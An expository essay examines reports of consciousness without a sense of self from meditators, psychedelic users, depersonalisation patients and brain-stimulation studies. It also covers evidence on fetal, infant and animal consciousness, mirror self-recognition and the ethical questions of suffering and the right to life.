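Some people say they have been conscious without any sense of self. They include meditators, people who have taken psychedelic drugs, and patients with psychiatric illness or epilepsy. If they are right, the claim that every experience includes at least an implicit awareness of oneself is false.

People who report experience without a self may mean different things by "self". Someone can lose the feeling that her body is hers, the sense of looking out from a particular place, the sense that she is the one acting or thinking, or the knowledge of her own life. She can lose one of these and keep the others. The amnesic patient K.C., for example, could not remember much of his life, but he still knew who he was.

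### Pure awareness in meditation

Several contemplative traditions describe a state of "pure awareness", in which a meditator is aware of being aware and of little or nothing else. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls this *minimal phenomenal experience* and suspects it is the simplest kind of consciousness. His working hypothesis is that it involves no sense of time, place or agency, no life story and no first-person point of view.

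Gamma and Metzinger (2021) surveyed meditators online in five languages for *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*. Metzinger emailed committed practitioners, who passed the survey on, and he later invited others through social media. Anyone who said they had experienced pure awareness chose one occasion and answered 92 questions about it on a slider from 0 to 100. Of 3,627 responses, 1,403 were complete enough to use. These respondents had a median age of 52, and 77% meditated regularly.

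Gamma and Metzinger then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. They settled on 12 groups, or factors, six of which relate to the self.

| Factor | One of its questions, in short | Aspect of the self |
|---|---|---|
| Time, Effort and Desire | Was there a sense of effort? | Agency |
| Thoughts and Feelings | Did memories come up by themselves? | Life story |
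| Sensory Perception in Body and Space | Did you have sensations of movement? | Body |
| Wakeful Presence | Did you have an experience of "here"? | Place |
| Witness Consciousness | Was a passive observer present? | Point of view |
| Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness | Was it like an emptiness or a void? | Any sense of self |

People who scored high on the last factor tended to report less of a sense of self. Gamma and Metzinger take this as evidence that "non-egoic self-awareness" exists, meaning an awareness that knows itself without anyone seeming to do the knowing. But factor analysis only shows which answers go together across a large group, so it doesn't show that any one person had an experience with no sense of body, place, agency or self.

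The answers were also rather unreliable. The survey included two almost identical questions about a quality of "radiance", and about half of the respondents gave answers that differed by more than 10 points. Gamma and Metzinger acknowledge that some people may have chosen their most impressive experience instead of their purest, and that the teachings of a tradition may have shaped their answers.

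If the meditators are right, their reports contradict only part of what Kriegel and Zahavi believe. Awareness that is aware of itself fits Kriegel's idea that every conscious state represents itself, but it conflicts with the further idea that this makes the person aware of *herself*. Guillot drew the same distinction on philosophical grounds.

### Ego dissolution

High doses of hallucinogenic drugs can cause what researchers call *ego dissolution*. *Looking for the Self* (Millière, 2017) describes it as an experience in which the sense of self dissolves and the boundary between oneself and the world disappears. *Selfless Memories* (Millière and Newen, 2022) quotes accounts that people have posted on Erowid, a website about drugs. Four of them are in the table.

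| Drug | The writer's account | What seems to have gone |
|---|---|---|
| Psilocybin | Forgot who they were, lost any idea of having a body, and no longer felt located behind their eyes | Life story, body and place |
| 5-MeO-DMT | Was "absolutely nothing but a sensory perceiver" | Everything except a perceiver |
| 5-MeO-DMT (a separate account) | "There was no me. There was no ego." | Unclear |
| 1P-LSD, a close relative of LSD | Felt that the senses were taking in information but "I" wasn't there to process it | The sense of being the one who perceives |

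These people chose to post their stories, and Millière and Newen picked out striking ones, so the accounts can't show how common such experiences are. If the aim is to find a single exception to a claim about all experience, that matters less than whether the writers meant what they seem to mean.

The third account is a good example, and Lin (2021) quotes more of it in *Memory and retrospective reports of totally selfless states of consciousness*. The writer also recalls being dead, being either in heaven or on the way to "meet my maker", and feeling full of bliss at the thought. These are thoughts about oneself. Perhaps the sense of self came and went, or perhaps "there was no me" was a dramatic way of saying that the writer felt very different from usual.

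The effects also depend heavily on the dose. Fortier-Davy and Millière report that low doses of LSD and psilocybin can make people think about themselves more often, while medium to high doses can temporarily stop such thoughts. With a high dose of DMT, very strong bodily sensations may arise and then abruptly vanish. A person who stops thinking about herself has lost reflective self-consciousness, which hardly anyone believes is part of every experience. The psilocybin account is more of a challenge because its writer had apparently also lost the sense of having a body and a location.

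### Depersonalisation

People with *depersonalisation* feel detached from themselves. Their emotions may seem to have faded, and they may feel unreal. Millière and Newen quote a severe case from a 2006 book by Daphne Simeon and Jeffrey Abugel, in which the person said that the experience of being someone had "switched off" and that body, thoughts and emotions no longer had an owner. Some patients avoid the word "I" when they talk about themselves.

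Depersonalisation can last for years, so people can describe it while it is happening. But a woman who complains that her thoughts have no owner must know which thoughts she means, and that other people would call them hers. She can still think of herself as herself. She seems to have lost a feeling that normally accompanies this knowledge.

This is awkward for both sides of the philosophical debate. Howell and Thompson doubted that ordinary experience contains any feeling of mineness, but it is hard to see how someone could notice the loss of a feeling that was never there. Zahavi and Kriegel can accept that point, but they have to explain how the patient's experiences continue without the feeling, unless she has lost something richer than the implicit awareness they have in mind.

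Similar episodes occur in epilepsy. Heydrich, Marillier and colleagues, in *Depersonalization‐ and derealization‐like phenomena of epileptic origin*, link depersonalisation to seizures that start in the premotor cortex, an area of the frontal lobe that helps plan movements. They link derealisation, in which the world seems unreal, to seizures in the temporal lobe. So a person's sense that she is real and her sense that the world is real probably depend on partly different brain areas.

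### Stimulating the precuneus

A man with epilepsy told Josef Parvizi, a neurologist at Stanford, that his sense of self was changing. He said he felt "like an observer to conversations that are happening in my mind" (Michigan Public, 2023). His seizures started in the anterior precuneus, an area of cortex towards the back of the hemisphere's inner surface.

Parvizi's team found eight more patients who had electrodes in the anterior precuneus for medical reasons, and passed small currents through the electrodes. According to *Causal evidence for the processing of bodily self in the anterior precuneus* (2023), all nine patients noticed changes in their sense of their body and its place in space. *Spatial localization of anterior precuneus for bodily self validated with brain stimulation* (Lyu and Parvizi, 2023) adds that stimulating other nearby sites had no such effect.

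In *Where in the brain is my sense of self?*, Goldman (2023) reports that stimulation on the right made the patients feel as if they were floating, usually with fairly pleasant emotions. Stimulation on the left made them feel as if they were falling, which was less pleasant. Parvizi doesn't know why the sides differ. Three patients described clear depersonalisation, but none had an out-of-body experience, and all still felt that they were inside their bodies.

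The sites lie just outside the *default mode network*, a set of areas that are active when people daydream or think about their past. Parvizi's colleague Dian Lyu told Scientific American, in *How the Brain Creates Your Physical Sense of Self*, that the brain therefore has one system for the bodily self and another for the narrative self. Parvizi says that stimulating the default mode network doesn't change people's sense of self. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the narrative self may depend on activity too widespread for a small current to disturb.

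Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, extended the work to 660 sites in the precuneus and neighbouring cingulate cortex of 63 patients. They excluded effects that patients reported during sham trials, which used no current, and effects that didn't recur when they stimulated the same site again. About 13% of the sites produced complex bodily experiences, including floating and depersonalisation. Sites only millimetres apart could differ completely. Those that produced an experience had stronger connections with the back of the insula than neighbouring sites that didn't.

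The man who lost his insula on both sides still said he had a sense of self, so a sense of self can't depend on that connection alone. The connection may instead determine whether a current in the precuneus or cingulate causes a feeling that people can report.

Henrik Ehrsson, who studies bodily illusions, would like to see behavioural tests of the precuneus effect as well as self-reports. But the reports have one great advantage over those of meditators and drug users, because patients gave them within moments of the experience. Their drawback is that nobody's self disappeared, since people who feel that they are floating still experience themselves as being somewhere.

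Some researchers would look for experience without a self in much simpler effects. *Understanding the neural bases of bodily self-consciousness* describes the flashes of light and tingling that stimulation can cause as experiences "devoid of self-representation". A flash of light is not about the person who sees it, but she might still be implicitly aware of seeing it, and nobody asked her whether she was.

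### Who was there to remember it?

The case against universal self-awareness is short:

1. If every experience includes an awareness of oneself, nobody ever has an experience without it.
2. Some people say that they have had such an experience, and at least one of them is right.
3. So some experiences do not include an awareness of oneself.

The best-known objection to premise 2 comes from Metzinger himself, who in 2003 accused people who report selfless states of contradicting themselves. If no self was present, how can the episode be part of anyone's autobiographical memory? Millière and Newen trace the idea back to the Buddhist philosophers Dignāga and Dharmakīrti, and set it out in roughly these steps:

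1. A person who reports a selfless experience says that *she* had it, and that she was not aware of herself at the time.
2. Nobody can accurately remember an experience as one she had unless she was aware of herself while having it.
3. So nobody can accurately report a selfless experience.

The argument shows only that we couldn't learn of selfless experiences from people's memories; such experiences may still happen. The reports also aren't absurd merely because they use "I". Just as a meditator who says "there was no time" means that she didn't feel time passing, one who says "there was no me" may mean that she wasn't aware of herself.

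Millière and Newen reject the second step. They regard remembering as partly constructive, with the brain retrieving the gist of an episode and filling it out with general knowledge. The brain can add the knowledge that "this happened to me" at that point, even if the original experience contained nothing of the kind. Ruhr University Bochum (2022), where Newen works, presents the conclusion as a reason to take such reports seriously.

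In one of their examples, an image of the French team celebrating on the pitch comes back to someone who watched the 2018 World Cup final on television. She needn't be in the scene, or even realise that she is remembering something she saw. The case of R.B., the patient whose memories didn't feel like his own, suggests that the sense of owning a memory is separate from what the memory contains. Similarly, a photograph can show an empty beach, and the photographer can still know that she took it.

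Lin is more cautious, and considers two ways in which people might remember an experience that lacked a self. They might remember it with a self added, though some philosophers would not count this as genuine memory because they think remembering can lose content but not gain any. Or they might remember it as it was, without a self, and still recognise the memory as their own. Lin accepts that the second case is possible but finds it as strange as the original experience.

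The strict view of memory seems too demanding here. The person correctly adds that the experience was hers, but she needn't include this in the scene she recalls. Millière and Newen have therefore shown that an accurate report is possible.

They have not shown that any actual report is accurate. Lin points out that people recall only part of any experience, so failing to remember a self is different from remembering that there was none. Similarly, the distracted driver may have experienced the road and forgotten it. Implicit self-awareness would be even easier to forget if, as its supporters say, people hardly notice it even at the time.

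If people can add a self to an experience when they reconstruct it from memory, they can presumably also leave out a self that was present, especially if they are meditators who have spent years reading that the self is an illusion. Some of Gamma and Metzinger's respondents may have been describing an event from decades earlier. Asking people sooner would reduce these errors, but meditators who stop to answer a question are likely to lose the state they are describing.

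### Whether a bare point of view remains

Another reply is that people report sincerely and remember well, but had not lost the whole self. Perhaps they lost the sense of their life story, body and agency, and kept only a point of view. The person who was "nothing but a sensory perceiver" described almost exactly this.

Lin discusses three suggestions of this kind from the philosopher Sascha Fink. In the first, people have several feelings of self at once and lose only some of them. In the second, the self seems to expand until it takes in everything, so it no longer contrasts with anything. In the third, people never had a feeling of self and have only now realised it. The third would not help Zahavi, because it means ordinary experience has no self in it either.

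The first suggestion fits most of the evidence. Stimulating the precuneus disturbed the patients' sense of their body and its location, and three felt detached from themselves, but all of them still felt they were inside their bodies. Even the person with severe depersonalisation could still talk about her condition. The psilocybin account is harder to explain this way, because its writer denied having a body, a location, a past or any idea of other minds, and mentioned only a dark void and a "now".

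Zahavi could say that the void was still present *to* someone, and that this is all he means by a minimal self. No report could then count against him, since a person who remembers an experience at all will remember it as having been like something. But "self-awareness" would then just be another name for the fact that the experience was conscious, so his view wouldn't show that consciousness always includes self-awareness in any further sense.

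### Sladky's two systems

In *From hidden springs to endless oceans*, Sladky (2026) accepts the reports and proposes how the brain could produce both ordinary experience and experience without a self. He builds on Friedrich Sanides's 1962 hypothesis that the cortex expanded from two older starting points, which Sladky identifies with the amygdala and the hippocampus.

The system around the amygdala includes the insula, the lower part of the prefrontal cortex, and the visual pathway that identifies objects. It represents things *egocentrically*, by what they mean for the animal's own body and needs. The system around the hippocampus includes much of the parietal cortex and the upper prefrontal cortex. It can represent things *allocentrically*, by their relations to one another. "The café is on my left" is egocentric, and "the café is north of the station" is allocentric.

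The two systems normally work together. Sladky suggests that in minimal phenomenal experience the hippocampal system becomes partly detached from the other, so the brain models the world without modelling what any of it means for oneself.

Sladky presents a theory without new data, and the existing data fit it only loosely. He cites people with damage to part of the amygdala who feel almost no fear and are unusually generous in experiments with money. But being unselfish is very different from having no sense of self. H.M. is a more serious difficulty, because he lost both the amygdala and the hippocampus but could still describe his own state of mind. Sladky can reply that H.M. kept most of the cortex in each system. But Sladky also places these two structures at the top of their systems, so losing both should have had a larger effect.

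Using an allocentric map also doesn't necessarily produce an experience without a self. Someone can think about where a café is relative to a station and still feel like herself. Sladky himself assigns the narrative self to the hippocampal system, which overlaps with the default mode network. Making that system more active could therefore bring up memories of a person's own life.

Sladky proposes to test the theory with *neurofeedback*, in which people in an fMRI scanner watch a signal that tracks their own brain activity and learn to change it. Some would unknowingly receive a sham signal from an unrelated brain network or another person. Afterwards, everyone would fill in a questionnaire about their experience. This would avoid relying on advanced meditators, since even they can't reliably reach such states in a noisy scanner. He suggests four things that people could train.

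| Training goal | Reason |
|---|---|
| More activity in the hippocampus relative to the amygdala | Tests the main idea directly |
| A weaker link between the hippocampus and the default mode network | Keeps out memories of one's own life |
| A stronger or weaker link between the brainstem's arousal centres and either system | Tests Metzinger's idea that pure awareness is the brain's model of its own alertness |
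| Changes in supporting areas, such as the visual cortex | May steady the state if the other methods fail |

The first is a fair test. If people who trained with the real signal reported experiences without a self much more often than those who trained with a sham signal, that would be better evidence than any survey of meditators. If they did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because Sladky says it would not disprove the overall approach and might only mean that people needed to train a different brain area. The questionnaires would also depend on memory, as earlier ones did.

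### Bliss without an owner

Sladky agrees with Solms that the brainstem and related structures produce most experience by regulating the body and making some things matter more than others, but disagrees that all experience is like this. If someone can be conscious with no needs, no values and nothing to do, then affect is not a constituent of consciousness, and Solms is wrong about what consciousness fundamentally is.

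The meditators' answers don't support so strong a conclusion, because most of their experiences seem to have involved feeling without much self. Gamma and Metzinger's respondents gave their highest ratings to questions about well-being and relaxation, and one of the 12 factors was "Peace, Bliss and Silence". Peace and bliss are ordinarily considered feelings. Gamma and Metzinger say that pure awareness is not itself an emotional state, although it can trigger joy or gratitude. Even Sladky speculates that it may feel good.

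Reports of bliss without a self are a greater problem for Damasio than for Solms. Damasio thinks bodily feeling makes an experience belong to someone, so a blissful experience that seems to belong to nobody should not occur. He could answer that the feeling of ownership had become too faint to notice or remember. Solms can accept the bliss more easily, but if feelings stop once needs are met, a meditator who wants nothing should feel very little rather than bliss.

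## Infants and other animals: feeling, self-recognition and memory

Unlike meditators and drug users, who lost an ordinary sense of self, babies have yet to develop one. They cry months before they recognise themselves in a mirror, and they recognise themselves before they can form lasting memories of events. An ability can't depend on another that appears long after it.

Sal-Sarria and colleagues use this reasoning to separate feeling from self-recognition and memory. The table shows their timetable, with ages before birth given in weeks of pregnancy (full term is about 40).

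| Age | What develops |
|---|---|
| 6–8 weeks | The first neurons of the brainstem's arousal system appear. |
| 19 weeks | The periaqueductal gray has receptors for several of the brain's chemical signals, including opioids. |
| 23–28 weeks | The fetus begins to have REM-like sleep. It stops reacting to a repeated vibration and reacts again to a new one. |
| 28–40 weeks | Sleep and waking alternate in organised cycles. |
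| Birth | The baby has powerful feelings that it can't control. |
| 18–24 months | The child recognises itself in a mirror. |
| 3–4 years | Memory for events starts to work, though much less well than an adult's. |
| The twenties | The prefrontal cortex finishes maturing, and control over feelings stops improving. |

They explain the order by anatomy. The brain matures roughly from the bottom up, so the brainstem's structure is nearly complete at birth, while the cortex and hippocampus keep developing for years.

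### Feeling before birth

Sal-Sarria and colleagues think that a simple kind of feeling probably begins in the third trimester, from about 28 weeks:

1. The brainstem's arousal system and the periaqueductal gray are enough to produce simple feelings.
2. Both are working by the third trimester.
3. So a fetus can probably feel something by then.

The second premise is fairly secure. People already dispute the first in the case of children with hydranencephaly, and the timetable doesn't support it. Sal-Sarria and colleagues also point out that a fetus late in pregnancy sleeps and wakes, takes an interest in new things and withdraws from unpleasant ones, behaviours they call hallmarks of consciousness in adults. But patients in unresponsive wakefulness also sleep and wake, and rats can learn to avoid shocks using only the spinal cord.

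In *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?*, Reissland (2026) argues that fetal movements and facial expressions point to elements of conscious states rather than reflexes. One element is "awareness", which some theories Reissland reviews define as the capacity to register sensory input. People with blindsight register input that they say they can't see, so awareness in this sense doesn't imply experience.

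Most neuroscientists think consciousness requires working connections between the thalamus and the cortex. Passos-Ferreira, in *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?*, says this system emerges at about 26 weeks. *When to create embryos or organoids for research* says that the pathways reach the cortex at 23 to 24 weeks, but that the brain doesn't consistently distinguish painful from harmless stimuli until about 33 weeks.

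The rival theories therefore predict much the same date for the start of consciousness. Even if we knew that a fetus was conscious at 34 weeks, we couldn't tell whether its brainstem or its cortex was responsible. Newborn puppies would be a better test. According to *Tail Docking of Canine Puppies*, a puppy can't consciously perceive pain until 14 to 21 days after birth, because its cortex has no working connections with the structures below it before then. If Solms is right, a puppy can consciously perceive pain before those connections form.

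*Fetal Pain* (Dominsky and Solt, 2026) reports that Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists held in 2010 that chemicals in the womb keep the fetus asleep. Later work found that fetuses are awake roughly 9% to 21% of the time in the last weeks of pregnancy. The college no longer relied on the argument in 2022, when it concluded that a fetus is unlikely to feel pain before 28 weeks.

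### What babies' brains do with tones and faces

Babies can't report what they experience, so researchers look for brain responses that accompany consciousness in adults. In one test, a baby hears many groups of five tones, each with four identical tones followed by a different one (AAAAB). Then the baby hears five identical tones (AAAAA). No tone in this group stands out from the others, so the group is surprising only to a listener who has learned the pattern across groups.

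In adults, this kind of surprise produces a large brain wave about 300 milliseconds later. Passos-Ferreira says the wave does not occur in adults who are comatose, asleep or not paying attention. Researchers have found a similar but slower response in three-month-olds, and another group found one in babies less than a week old.

That group also reported the response in fetuses from 35 weeks. Frohlich and Bayne (2024), in *Markers of consciousness in infants*, caution that these fetuses may have heard AAAAB as a single sound, because they didn't react to an ordinary odd tone. In that case, AAAAA would have been just another odd sound, which adults can respond to unconsciously.

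The results for babies are better, but they may show attention rather than consciousness. An adult who is reading may miss the change in pattern and still be fully conscious, so a baby who fails the test might be conscious too. If a baby passes, we can infer consciousness only by assuming that the response means the same in a developing brain as in an adult one.

For *A neural marker of perceptual consciousness in infants* (2013), Sid Kouider and colleagues showed 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months faces that were masked by other images and varied in visibility. The infants' brains produced a late wave that changed at about the point where the researchers expected a face to become perceptible, rather than simply growing with visibility. The wave began after about 900 milliseconds in the youngest infants and 750 in the older ones. Science News' *Disputed signs of consciousness seen in babies’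 brains* reports that some researchers doubted that the wave reflects conscious experience.

Babies also have an attentional blink, a brief period after seeing one picture when they miss a second. It lasts about 1,200 milliseconds in five-month-olds, compared with about 200 in adults. If babies are conscious, their experience probably changes more slowly than ours.

One finding suggests the opposite. Adults often fail to see an object if four dots surround it and stay on the screen after it disappears. Yusuke Nakashima and colleagues found in 2021 that babies under seven months still perceive the object. The usual explanation is that the dots disrupt feedback from higher visual areas to lower ones, and that young babies have little of this feedback. According to *recurrent processing theory*, conscious vision requires such feedback, so these babies would have no conscious vision, even though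 they detect objects that adults miss.

Passos-Ferreira suggests that young babies may have feedback within the visual areas and lack only the later feedback from the frontal and parietal lobes, though she admits that this is speculative. The finding is about sight, so it isn't evidence against babies feeling pain.

Frohlich and Bayne look for an age at which several of these signs appear together, rather than rely on any one, and conclude that babies are probably conscious by five months, if not earlier. Combining signs is a sensible way to reduce the risk of error, but most of their signs depend on activity in the cortex. If feelings arise in the brainstem, as Solms believes, all the signs could appear months after babies begin to feel. Frohlich and Bayne also say that their approach can't easily deal with pain.

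For *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) surveyed people at two conferences on consciousness. Of the 247 who replied, 75% thought newborns are conscious and 9% thought they are not. About half (49%) thought self-consciousness begins after six months. The survey didn't define self-consciousness, which on Zahavi's view begins with the first experience.

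The same proportion, 87%, thought that newborns have sensory experiences and that they have feelings. Nobody has found an age at which babies have one without the other. So although development can help to separate consciousness from self-recognition and memory, it doesn't show whether affect is part of every experience.

### The mirror test

In the children's version of Gallup's mirror test, a parent secretly puts a red spot on the child's face. A one-year-old typically treats the reflection as a playmate and doesn't reach for the spot, while two-year-olds do reach for it and so pass the test. Chimpanzees also pass but macaques fail, which led Gallup to propose that self-awareness evolved only once, in the ancestors of the great apes.

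Researchers have since reported that bottlenose dolphins, Asian elephants, magpies and the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, passed the mirror test. The wrasse has no hands, so researchers mark its throat and watch whether it scrapes the mark against something. In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) put a brown mark on each of 14 fish. All 14 scraped their throats, but only when they had a mirror.

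Most experimenters let animals get used to a mirror for days or weeks before marking them. Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror, so that they could time what happened:

1. Seven of the nine attacked their reflection, as they would attack a rival.
2. The attacks stopped, and the fish mostly kept away from the mirror.
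3. All nine then approached it and made unusual movements while watching the reflection, as if to see whether it moved with them.
4. Six scraped their throats within two hours of first seeing the mirror, always after these movements had ended. The quickest took about half an hour.

Sogawa and colleagues conclude that the fish must already have had a sense of self, because they had no time to acquire one. They compare the fish to adults in Papua New Guinea who recognised themselves within minutes of first seeing a mirror. The fish's speed is evidence that they didn't need weeks of gradual training. But a fish could learn in half an hour that its reflection moves when it does, without having a sense of self.

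In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, the primatologist Frans de Waal wrote that it takes a generous interpretation of an earlier wrasse experiment to say the fish were inspecting themselves. A wrasse might instead mistake its reflection for another fish with a parasite, and check its own throat in response. An experiment by Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), reported in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, makes this harder to believe. Wrasse that had passed the mirror test became less aggressive towards photographs of their own face, even on a stranger's body, but went on attacking strangers' faces. They evidently treat their own face as special, though it might be only a face they have learned is harmless.

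Failing the mark test proves very little. An adult who has been blind from birth would fail it, and so would an animal that saw the mark and didn't care. An animal that is usually muddy, for example, might ignore a smear of paint. *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* used the wrasse partly because it notices spots on skin and has a reason to respond to them.

Sal-Sarria and colleagues think that one-year-olds fail the mirror test because of the spatial reasoning it requires. A child has always found itself in one place, inside its body, and the mirror seems to put it somewhere else as well. Understanding this depends on parts of the cortex that develop slowly. The explanation is plausible for children, but the wrasse passes without a cortex like ours. Either there is another way to solve the problem or the fish is doing something simpler.

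Passing the mirror test shows at most that an animal can connect a reflection with its own body. *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* acknowledges that passing does not settle whether the animal has *private* self-awareness, meaning awareness of its own mental states. The test also cannot detect the implicit self-awareness that Zahavi describes, since a baby could have it and still not understand mirrors.

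Other evidence suggests that children keep track of themselves in some ways much earlier. According to *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness*, newborns can tell their own cry from other babies' within a day of birth, though perhaps only because it sounds familiar. In *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, researchers briefly showed 55 one-year-olds a face on the left or right of a screen, and the babies looked towards where they thought it had been. The face later reappeared in the same place. Babies who had chosen correctly kept looking there for longer, as if they were more confident.

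That result helps higher-order theorists, who have to explain how infants could be aware of their own mental states. But it doesn't help them explain how newborns could be, and a brain could measure how reliable its information is without having a thought about itself.

### Why adults don't remember being babies

Adults can recall almost nothing from their first few years, which psychologists call *infantile amnesia*. Sal-Sarria and colleagues attribute it mainly to the hippocampus and connected structures, which take several years to mature.

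Other kinds of memory work much earlier. To become attached to the people who look after them, babies must learn who comforts them. Even a fetus can learn to associate tastes and sounds with something pleasant or unpleasant. A toddler may therefore become afraid of a dog that knocked her over and still dislike dogs as an adult without knowing why.

A two-year-old who reaches for the spot on her face can recognise herself but will probably remember nothing of that day later. So children don't need a lasting record of their lives to recognise themselves. This fits the case of K.C., who knew what sort of person he was although he couldn't relive any event from his past. The evidence from children is weaker in one respect, because a child may form a memory, use it for some weeks and then lose it.

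### LeDoux's proposal for mammals

LeDoux uses brain anatomy to suggest which of Tulving's three kinds of consciousness other mammals *might* have.

| Group | Brain area | Kind of consciousness it might allow |
|---|---|---|
| All mammals | Medial cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere, including the hippocampus and medial prefrontal cortex | Anoetic: tacit feelings, such as familiarity |
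| Primates | Lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the outer side | Noetic: explicit awareness of objects and facts, without words |
| Humans, and possibly other great apes | Lateral frontal pole, at the very front | Autonoetic: awareness of oneself in the past and future |

LeDoux thinks each kind of consciousness could have made behaviour more flexible. A vague feeling that something is right might help a mouse choose where to forage, and an explicit idea of what will happen might help a monkey choose between two actions. Great apes have the lateral frontal pole and other primates don't, but he proposes autonoetic consciousness outright only for humans.

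The difference in mirror tests between chimpanzees and macaques seems to fit this scheme. The magpies and wrasse don't fit it, unless they pass the test in some other way. LeDoux does not extend the proposal beyond mammals, because he thinks comparisons with human brains become less useful the more distantly related a species is.

Brain damage raises a more serious problem for LeDoux's proposal. The man studied by Philippi's team had lost much of his medial prefrontal cortex and the region around his hippocampus, yet he felt pain and still had a sense of himself. If anoetic consciousness depends on those areas, he should have lost much of it. LeDoux could reply that some of the tissue survived. He says that his proposal is speculative and that hardly anyone has studied the brain basis of anoetic consciousness in humans.

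Even if he is right about the anatomy, an animal with the necessary areas might process information unconsciously. LeDoux doesn't think its behaviour could settle the question, any more than it could for children with hydranencephaly. For example, injured animals show less pain-like behaviour after a local anaesthetic, but he says this doesn't prove they were in pain, because unconscious processes control that behaviour.

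### The case for wider animal sentience

The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, published in 2024 and signed by nearly 600 scientists, says that other mammals and birds are almost certainly conscious. According to Scientific American, it also says there is "at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in all vertebrates" and in many invertebrates. It concludes that people must take the welfare of these animals into account.

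Solms signed the declaration, as we would expect, since fish, frogs and reptiles all have the brainstem structures he considers important. Those structures evolved more than 500 million years ago, whereas the mammalian cortex began to form only about 300 million years ago. Anil Seth, who thinks consciousness probably depends on the cortex, also signed.

Michel accepts that mammals and birds are conscious. Birds have no layered cortex like ours, but part of their forebrain does a similar job. Fish and insects have nothing equivalent, so he denies that they are conscious. In the survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 74% of respondents said that some fish are conscious, 48% said the same of flies and 41% of worms.

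The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who helped develop the argument from unlimited associative learning, suggests looking in animals for mental abilities that are linked to consciousness in people. If people can learn something only when they consciously perceive it, and a bee can learn it too, that is some evidence that the bee is conscious. LeDoux agrees that such abilities are better evidence than reflexes, but he doesn't regard them as proof.

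The two positions are compatible, because the declaration says only that consciousness in these animals is a realistic possibility, and LeDoux says only that nobody has demonstrated it. LeDoux also accepts that people should err on the side of caution in ethical decisions. Birch similarly argues in his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience* that where there is a realistic possibility that an animal can suffer, people should take precautions in proportion to the risk.

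LeDoux cites the biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins, who warns that tying animal welfare to consciousness may harm animals, because their protection would then depend on a question nobody can answer. Her warning applies most to people who demand proof of consciousness. Birch's approach doesn't demand proof, though someone must still judge which possibilities are realistic.

### Suffering and the right to life

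It is cruel to hit a dog but not a smartphone, however advanced the phone is. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer holds that any creature able to suffer has an interest in not suffering, and that equal suffering matters equally whatever the species. On this view, a newborn or a fish doesn't need any idea of itself for its pain to count.

Singer thinks that killing is different. A creature that is aware of itself over time can want to go on living, and killing it frustrates that wish. In 1972 the philosopher Michael Tooley made a stronger claim, that only such a creature has a right to life. Roughly, his argument was:

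1. A creature can have a right to something only if it is able to want it.
2. To want to go on existing, a creature must think of itself as something that continues over time.
3. Newborn babies can't think of themselves in this way.
4. So newborn babies have no right to life.

Most people find the conclusion unacceptable. *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* describes wide agreement that a conscious human who can feel pain has full moral status. The first premise, that having a right to something requires being able to want it, is the easiest to reject, because a baby can have a right to an inheritance long before it can want one.

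Tooley's test also doesn't require the ability to relive one's past. K.C. lacked that ability, but he could reason about the long-term effects of his decisions, so he could think of himself as continuing over time. A good reason not to base the right to life on *autonoetic* consciousness is that doing so would exclude him.

These questions also affect how people think about fetuses. Passos-Ferreira (2026), in *Infant Consciousness*, notes that many people would restrict abortion once a fetus becomes conscious, while others think abortion rights don't depend on consciousness. Some people who hold the second view still accept that doctors should try to prevent fetal pain during surgery.

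### Pain relief for newborns

Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns without adequate anaesthesia. Many doctors thought a newborn's nervous system was too immature for conscious pain, and some feared the risks of opioid drugs. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and Paul Hickey published an influential paper showing that painful procedures cause a large stress response in newborns. Newborns who received adequate anaesthesia had fewer complications and deaths.

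Those benefits justify pain relief even for a doctor who doubts that newborns are conscious. A doctor who thinks they probably are has a further and stronger reason, which is to prevent suffering. This reason holds even though the baby can't recognise itself and won't remember the operation. The surgical patients who squeezed a hand to signal pain also forgot it, but their pain still mattered.

Pain is harder to judge before birth than after it. In the 1990s, researchers in London compared two groups of fetuses that needed a needle put into a blood vessel. In one group the needle went through the fetus's abdomen, which has nerves, and in the other it went into the umbilical cord where it joins the placenta, which has none. Stress hormones rose only in the first group. In a later trial, they rose less when the fetus was first given the opioid fentanyl. These studies show that a fetus reacts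 to injury from about 18 to 20 weeks, but not that it feels pain, because stress hormones can rise without any experience of pain.

Dominsky and Solt therefore recommend weighing the benefits and risks of each procedure for the woman and the fetus, without first settling whether the fetus is conscious. They warn that an anaesthetic given to the woman may not reach the fetus in a useful amount, especially if it numbs only part of her body. Doctors also sometimes give the fetus a drug that paralyses its muscles, which keeps it still during the operation but does not relieve pain.
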